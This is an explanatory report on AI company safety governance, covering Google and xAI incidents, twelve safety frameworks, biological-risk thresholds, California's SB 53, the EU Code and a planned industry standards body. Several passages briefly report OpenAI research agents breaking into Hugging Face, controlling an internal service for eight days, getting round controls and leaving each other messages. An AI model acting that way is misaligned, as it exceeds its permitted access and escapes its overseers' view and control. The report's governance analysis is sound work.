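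Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told *TechCrunch* that it was sparse and had come too late. The card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published fuller results at the end of April. In a later technical report, it disclosed that the model had crossed the alert threshold for hacking, though not the critical level, which an outside security expert would have wanted to know in March.

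In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Developers at the summit had promised to be open about how they assessed risks and how outsiders, including governments, took part. PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, complained about the delay and Google's failure to name the outside testers. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside organisations had tested its models.

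The Seoul commitments set no deadline for a model card, so whether Google broke them is debatable. The episode is more useful as evidence about corporate structure. Google had plenty of the lawyers, compliance staff and safety researchers that a start-up might lack, but it had apparently not given any of them the authority to hold back a release until the report was ready.

Google's reporting has since improved. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a report explaining how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers independent outside testing, attempts to get round the safeguards, and the risk of losing control of the model. In it, Google also reported that AI was automating parts of its AI research but had not significantly accelerated that research overall.

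### Google's changes of 2026

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch and several senior researchers had left for competitors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title on 5 August to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Alphabet's shares fell around 5%.

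Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company had more freedom to make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean had reason to present his new venture well, but he had also spent 27 years at Google and knew how much freedom its researchers had.

Later that month, Google prepared to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some people inside the company feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. In 2024, Google had moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into Google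 DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models.

The new arrangement separates the team from the managers who have to deliver Gemini, in line with the three lines of defence model. However, lobbying staff have their own reasons to dislike a finding that a model is dangerous, since it could reach legislators. A risk team that reported to a chief risk officer or to Alphabet's audit committee would be independent of both Gemini's managers and the lobbying department.

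Google held back its best model while under pressure to catch up. On 30 September it announced that it would temporarily withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public and restrict access to it (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). About two weeks later it released the model to developers and businesses worldwide (Slashdot, *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026, quoting Reuters). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, describes Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Anca Dragan has led safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind since before the reorganisation, so at least some of the technical safety leadership stayed in place. The two-week delay was short, but in 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before reporting on it.

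### How Grok's instructions escaped review

xAI has changed owners and legal form quickly. It started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, *CNBC* later reported. In March 2025 it merged with X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business. Its main product, Grok, is a chatbot that also replies publicly to posts on X, so millions of people can see a mistake within minutes.

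Like other chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before it reads a user's message. Changing a few lines can alter every answer. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone.

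At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change broke its internal policies and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it takes effect.

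Software companies commonly set up their systems to reject a change until a second person has approved it. At xAI, either the system did not enforce this or somebody could override it, and the company did not explain which. It also did not disclose who made the change, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), or what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

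When xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change, it also admitted that the company had failed to prevent it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out that xAI had given the same kind of explanation in February. The company therefore had almost three months to make a second approval compulsory, which a small team with no dedicated safety staff could have done in a day.

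xAI announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

None of these prevented the next failure. Late on 7 July, xAI updated code that helped assemble Grok's instructions, and the update restored old lines that were no longer supposed to be in use. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok replied in kind to users' extremist posts, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

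According to xAI, staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and switched off Grok's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. The company apologised on 12 July. It said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it promised to publish the new prompt.

xAI did not call the July update unauthorised. The checks it had promised in May covered edits to the prompt, while this change came through other code, so an engineer could have followed the new rule and still caused the failure. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed to see the complete instructions that Grok would receive, or run the new version on a sample of real posts before release.

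Publishing the prompts helped outsiders somewhat. Reporters could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and had deleted this line during the incident. But xAI attributed the failure mainly to the old lines, which were not in the current published prompt, so the public had an incomplete copy of Grok's instructions.

### xAI's framework and the image scandal

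At the Seoul summit, xAI had promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It met the deadline with an eight-page draft that applied only to future models. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but that deadline passed in May, during the week of the South Africa incident. The finished Risk Management Framework is dated 20 August. The Future of Life Institute found that it identified no oversight body.

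xAI was also late to report on the safety of the models themselves. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July, a day after switching off Grok's replies on X, and published the model card six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the launch.

A more serious failure followed in late December 2025, when X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or very little clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

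Musk warned on 3 January 2026 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but still let subscribers make them. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. *Reuters* reporters still obtained some sexualised images from Grok in February, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

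This was more a product decision than a mistake in review. Grok's editing feature undressed people in photographs because users asked it to, and nobody had to bypass a check. *CNN* reported in January that Musk had earlier complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three people who worked on safety, including the head of product safety, had left in the weeks before the scandal. A stricter rule for prompt changes would not have prevented this, because what xAI needed was someone with the authority to delay the feature over Musk's objections.

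In February, former employees told *The Verge* that safety had little standing at xAI, and one called safety "a dead org". Musk responded to similar criticism by arguing that safety was everyone's job and did not belong in a separate department with no power. The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports his point about powerless departments. But if everyone is responsible for safety, it is hard to say who should have tested the image editor on a photograph of a child. By the time the former employees spoke to *The Verge*, half of xAI's 12 founders had also left, including Babuschkin, who had explained the February 2025 incident to the public.

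### Comparing the two companies

Neither company has published how many people must approve a change. At Google, the Launch Review forum must approve a new model, and a product built on that model needs a further review. At xAI in May 2025, one person could change what Grok told the public, and xAI responded by requiring at least one more person to approve such changes. Google's arrangement makes it much harder for a single employee to do damage.

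Internal review is less effective against mistakes that all the reviewers share. In February 2024, Gemini's image generation feature, which had presumably passed Google's reviews, depicted German soldiers from the Second World War as people of colour. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where this made no sense.

How quickly each company corrected a failure depended a lot on the kind of failure:

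| Failure | Time to first correction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | About two days after complaints spread | Google kept the feature off for about six months |
| No model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 22 days | Google published fuller results at the end of April |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | About a day | xAI published its prompts and promised new checks |
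| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | About 16 hours | xAI removed the old code |
| Sexualised images from Grok, from December 2025 | About two weeks | Some images still got through in February |

xAI was fast when it could undo a change. It was slow when the correction meant giving up a popular feature, and Google was slow when it had to publish something. The more telling difference is in what each did after the first correction. Google left its image feature off until it had a replacement, at some cost to its reputation, while xAI launched a new model the day after its worst incident of 2025.

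Google's recent safety reports are far more detailed than anything xAI published in 2025, but xAI was more open about why things went wrong. Within days of the July failure, it gave the time of the faulty update and quoted the instructions responsible. Google was much less forthcoming about why a model that millions of people could use had no safety report.

Size and age do not explain all of this. Musk has strong views about what Grok should be willing to say, and he could probably have overruled a large safety department as easily as a small one. Grok also answers in public, whereas most of Gemini's conversations are private, so outsiders are more likely to hear about Grok's mistakes. Google can also afford to wait, since Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, while *Bloomberg* reported that xAI lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of that year on revenue of $107 million.

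Changes within each company may be better evidence of how structure affects safety than the contrast between them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report in March 2025 and held back Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. It had the same parent both times, so the parent's age and resources cannot account for the improvement. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has more than 20 years' experience of launching rockets and whose engineers have to review changes carefully before a flight. If SpaceX reviewed changes to Grok as carefully, any drop in failures would be easier to attribute to structure, because the chief executive would be the same.

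## Twelve company safety frameworks compared

Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, had each written a safety framework by December 2025, without a common template. Most were keeping a promise they had made at the Seoul summit.

The frameworks have a similar outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looks for nine elements in each one. All twelve companies described safeguards for releasing a model, some kind of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine used capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, so its influence probably explains some of the similarity.

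The companies agreed less about when to stop, with nine of the twelve setting conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. But METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how firmly the company had committed to it.

### Scoring the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the companies' commitments. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from a 2025 risk management scheme that several of them had helped to write, and which draws on practice in nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing decisions about them. One criterion, for example, gives a company credit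 for stating the most risk it will accept from each danger, perhaps as a number of deaths.

The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, which made 780 scores. A company got 0% if it did not mention a subject and 50% for a reasonably detailed treatment with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more checked them for consistency. The team published its reasons for every score, so a company can point to any passage it thinks they misread.

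Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that SaferAI had helped with its framework, came third with 24%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They did much worse on independent checks. Seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. METR had found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but the median score for governance was only 20%.

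Almost none of the companies committed to looking for dangers that were not already on their lists. Nine scored zero on this and the other three scored no more than 10%. Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI's original framework included a programme to find new categories of risk, but that the company later dropped it from the document. Such a programme might have helped OpenAI recognise its agents' message board as a danger in 2026, but only if the people running the programme had heard about the messages.

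### What a score on paper can show

These scores measure what the frameworks say, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its framework. The difference can be large for risk culture, where companies earned credit for building awareness of risk into everyday work. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Drills are useful, and OpenAI's on-call staff might have handled the June 2026 alert differently if they had practised stopping a run. But a company that holds drills without mentioning them in its framework would get the same low score as one that holds none.

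xAI shows the opposite error. It scored 50% on risk culture, partly for raising the possibility of surveying employees about future developments, and 75% for its promises to whistleblowers. By February 2026, former employees were telling reporters that safety had little standing there. Stelling and colleagues also pointed out that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded them on hacking tests.

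Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, below xAI's 16%, partly because the researchers lowered its score when it stopped naming its internal councils in the framework in 2025. The councils may have continued to operate as before, but the lower score is fair in one respect, because outsiders can no longer check whether a named council approved a release.

A high score therefore means that a company has made promises others can hold it to, but those promises may still be unwise. A company could score well by clearly defining a threshold that is far too high, or by hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. The benchmark is also based on the debatable assumption that practices from older industries suit AI developers.

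Small differences in score, such as Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, mean little because the scale jumps from 25% to 50% and reasonable reviewers could disagree about which of the two a passage deserves. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic got full marks for specifying how often it would test its models and shared the top score for its promise to pause, but it has since replaced both commitments.

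### Grading conduct as well as promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, research papers, news reports and a voluntary company survey. Five of the nine companies also appear in the SaferAI study.

| Company | SaferAI score, overall | SaferAI score, governance | Index grade, overall | Index grade, governance |
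|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

Both methods rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank Google DeepMind and xAI differently. When earlier ratings showed the same pattern, Stelling and colleagues explained that other assessments give credit for safety research and model cards, while theirs counts only explicit commitments. On this evidence, Google DeepMind's practice is better than its framework suggests and xAI's is worse, which fits what is known about both companies.

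The index has its own weaknesses. Its overall grades combine subjects as different as harm to today's users, military contracts and human extinction, and the experts gave only brief reasons for them. The index is more useful for tracking changes in behaviour. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached agreed danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative. Seven months earlier, METR had counted all four companies among those with conditions for halting development.

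### One danger under three frameworks

Assistance with biological weapons is a good test of how much these differences matter, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, but still used the existing one on 1 September to rate its Astra model "Critical" for hacking. Anthropic last revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Google DeepMind's wording below is from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. Version 3.1 has since added a lower tier for less severe harm.

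| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | "High": gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | Lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | None |
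| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Test results and reasoning in regular Risk Reports | Tests against an alert threshold, then a safety case |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with internal advice and board oversight | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Duty at the main threshold | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | At least level 3 protections against misuse and theft | Safeguards and an accepted safety case before external release |
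| Duty at the higher threshold | Safeguards during development, even if no release is planned | Level 3 protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic set fairly similar main thresholds. If a model could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, both companies would have to add strong safeguards before releasing it. Google DeepMind probably would too, although it would first have to decide whether the expected harm was "severe", which it does not define.

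Other companies define severe harm, but their thresholds differ. Stelling and colleagues reported that OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A weapon that might kill 500 people would therefore fall more clearly under xAI's framework than OpenAI's.

The three frameworks diverge much more at higher levels of ability. Suppose a company trains a model that can run an automated laboratory and produce a known, legally regulated pathogen without human help, but has no plans to release the model. OpenAI would have to treat the model as Critical and put safeguards in place during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has done so.

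At Anthropic, the same model would reach only the lower threshold, because the pathogen is not new. Anthropic would have to maintain its level 3 protections, but it might not have to describe the model in a Risk Report, which must cover unreleased models only if they raise concerns about sabotage or automated research. Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse would not apply until the company wanted to release the model externally. The same model could therefore lead one company to stop work, another to maintain its existing protections and the third to review it later.

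Now suppose a model could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team trying to create a new pathogen. The model would cross Anthropic's higher threshold and probably OpenAI's. OpenAI would again have to halt development until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and give policymakers ideas for detecting such threats. At this level, Anthropic recommends much stronger security across the industry, enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to provide it alone. Google DeepMind's response might depend on whether a team with millions of dollars counts as "medium resourced".

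These examples assume that everyone agrees on what the model can do, but companies have to infer this from tests, and none of the three thresholds includes a pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers tests on laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting and protein function, among others. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics.

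Such tests are informative, but they measure parts of scientific work and do not show directly whether a novice could make a weapon. Someone still has to decide when the results amount to "meaningful" help, and two companies could reach different conclusions from identical results, so it matters who decides. Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI's leaders can make this decision without the Safety Advisory Group's involvement.

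### Learning from different approaches

While the science is this unsettled, companies may learn more by trying different rules than by all adopting the same one. Anthropic, for example, found that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve the tests, so it lengthened the interval. If a regulator had required three-month testing across the industry in 2023, every company would have had the same problem and no better schedule to compare it with.

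Variation among the frameworks has produced some good ideas, including at companies that do not lead in AI capability. A company outside the five leading developers scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria in the SaferAI study. Amazon gave the most detailed account of how it protects model weights, and G42 made the firmest promise of yearly external audits. These companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to make those promises hard to keep.

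The learning argument holds only if companies copy what works, and they have done little of this. The median score was a third of what a company could reach by adopting its peers' best commitments. The gap was widest in governance, where adopting the best commitments would have earned 75% and the median score was 20%. Companies in other industries have used risk committees and internal audit for decades, so AI developers have little reason to wait for more research before adopting them.

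The case for variation is much stronger in risk analysis, where even the best existing commitments would have scored only 39%. Nobody yet has a good way to calculate how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a biological attack, and requiring a single method could make it harder to find a better one.

Differences between the frameworks cause the most difficulty for outsiders. A legislator who wants to know whether OpenAI is more careful than Google DeepMind about biological weapons has to compare different kinds of user, harm and evidence. Enforcing the frameworks is even harder. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less, and a company that says only that it "may" pause can hardly be in breach if it doesn't. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks currently suit internal experimentation better than external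 accountability.

Companies could make their frameworks easier to compare, even without agreeing on the same tests, if each published how it would classify the same few hypothetical models and what it would then have to do. This would take little effort and would reveal disagreements like those above before companies had to make these decisions about a real model.

### Promises that depend on rivals

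Google DeepMind and at least one other company may take competitors' models into account when deciding on safeguards. Companies use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what is already available elsewhere.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Meta built the comparison into its threshold, which applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not reach the threshold.

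These clauses have a serious justification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

One careless release can lower the safety standard for every developer and give attackers blocked by one model more alternatives. OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly guard against this by comparing a model's biological capabilities with what people could do with older tools or without generative AI. A rival's release therefore does not change whether they judge the model dangerous, but it can still change how they respond to the danger.

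Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. The current version has a stronger check. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a Risk Report themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic also judges industry-wide risk to be high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

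Anthropic has also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safeguards, and to delay its own work until it can, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk. This promise is valuable but hard to trigger, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and a single careless one releases it from the promise. One careless competitor may also be all a company needs to argue that its own marginal risk is low.

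Better information about rivals and a minimum standard that no developer could ignore would both help. Anthropic wants independent third parties to eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for, among other things, "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability. Companies could still compete on safety above such a minimum, but they could no longer cite a rival's failure to meet it as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

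## From company frameworks to common rules and auditors

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily and could amend them as they liked. Since 2025, California and the European Union have attached legal duties to these documents. Leading American developers have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and three of them plan to create a body to set common standards. These rules mostly concern how a company organises its safety work, and the company still decides how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

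### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, use outside assessors, respond to incidents and make sure that staff carry out the framework's procedures. The framework must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

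SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says. A company could set a very high threshold and still comply, as long as it described the threshold and kept to it. The law constrains companies more once they have a framework. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it may not mislead the public about whether it follows the framework. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing the model card, and could not lawfully do the same now.

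The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 15 minutes. A public lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, and companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

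The Code regulates a company's internal organisation in more detail than SB 53 does. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer's framework must explain who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk. The Code separates four responsibilities, much as the three lines of defence do: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and independently checking the work. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Directors who see that estimate can ask for safeguards months before the model arrives.

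| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published, with redactions for trade secrets and security | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Responsibility | Describe internal governance practices | Assign oversight, management, monitoring and independent checks |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
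| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | Risk assessment throughout a model's development and use |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | Yearly reminders of company policy encouraged; a separate EU law bans retaliation |

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get round controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone and what a hacking test is designed to produce. The Code fits the case better because it treats serious cybersecurity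 breaches as a separate category, to be reported within five days.

The public will learn little from California's reports in any case. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate if they think the company has broken the law or reasonably believe it is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and inform directors every quarter. These rules address part of the complaint about whistleblower laws in the 2024 open letter by AI company employees.

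However, the protection is narrow. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed agents leaving each other messages might not be covered. The law also does not list private investigators such as METR among the people an employee may approach, so it might not have helped Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also thought European protections were inadequate. They asked the AI Office to set up its own channel where AI whistleblowers could communicate anonymously, and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

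### How OpenAI assigned its legal duties

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework under the Code.

California's SB 53 has already led OpenAI to adopt a second, stricter definition of severe harm. In the company's older *Preparedness Framework*, which it still uses, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The new document uses SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, although the law also counts serious injuries towards the 50 and OpenAI's definition leaves them out.

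The framework assigns the main duties as follows:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Complying with SB 53 | OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company in the group |
| Complying with the EU Code | OpenAI Ireland Limited |
| Overseeing risk for EU purposes | The Irish company's board |
| Advising on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts where appropriate |
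| Managing changes to the framework | Legal department |
| Reviewing material changes | Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board |

These are companies, committees and departments. Individual posts appear mainly in a list of people who may propose changes to the document. The list includes the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer. Within about two months of publication, the head of safety systems had left and OpenAI had divided up the preparedness work.

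A regulator can tell from this division of duties which company to fine. The division is less useful to someone on call who has to decide whether to stop a test, as OpenAI's responders had to on Saturday 27 June. The agents' behaviour that weekend fell under both of the incident plans that OpenAI refers to in its framework, one for AI safety and one for cybersecurity, but the framework does not specify who chooses between them.

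The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal use. It probably did not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI has nevertheless committed itself to more than it was previously required to do. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, draw up a plan to correct this. It also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. An assessor could later compare this record with what happened. The Irish directors are unlikely to stop a training run in California, but they could plausibly object to a release in the EU, where their company is the legal provider of OpenAI's models.

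### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives two examples, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, though neither is named in the law. OpenAI lists both among the influences on its framework but does not claim there that it holds an ISO 42001 certificate.

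ISO 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, similar to the safety management systems of older industries. A company must adopt a policy, assign roles, assess risks and the effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. To certify a company, an outside firm examines its documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow the documented procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

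If such a firm audited a developer whose new model might help someone make a pathogen, the auditors would ask whether the company has a procedure for this situation, whether the right people followed it and whether they recorded their reasons. A company can follow its procedure perfectly and still reach a bad decision, but the auditors would not normally repeat the biological tests or judge whether the threshold was too high. The standard applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, so a bank with a customer service chatbot can hold the same certificate.

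OpenAI's experience with information security illustrates the problem. The company holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an older standard that works in much the same way, and listed it among its safeguards six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Despite the certification, agents controlled an internal service at OpenAI for eight days. The certificate may not have covered the research network, and no security standard can guarantee that breaches will never happen.

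Certification is more useful for finding functions a company lacks. Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit, which ISO 42001 requires for certification.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in July 2026, shortly before he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind. OpenAI said in mid-September that the biggest AI companies were working on one, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). About a week later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

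According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a detailed account of that report, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and qualify auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

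The plan also left open which companies the standards would cover. The authority would define which models count as "frontier", and the planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments. Those companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

The people under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but both would have conflicts of interest, because METR might want the authority to qualify it as an auditor and Christiano is a director of OpenAI's foundation.

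The largest gap in the plan was the authority's powers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies had modelled the authority on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms, but that nobody had set out how it would enforce its rules.

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit organisation funded by brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects their records, fines them and can expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

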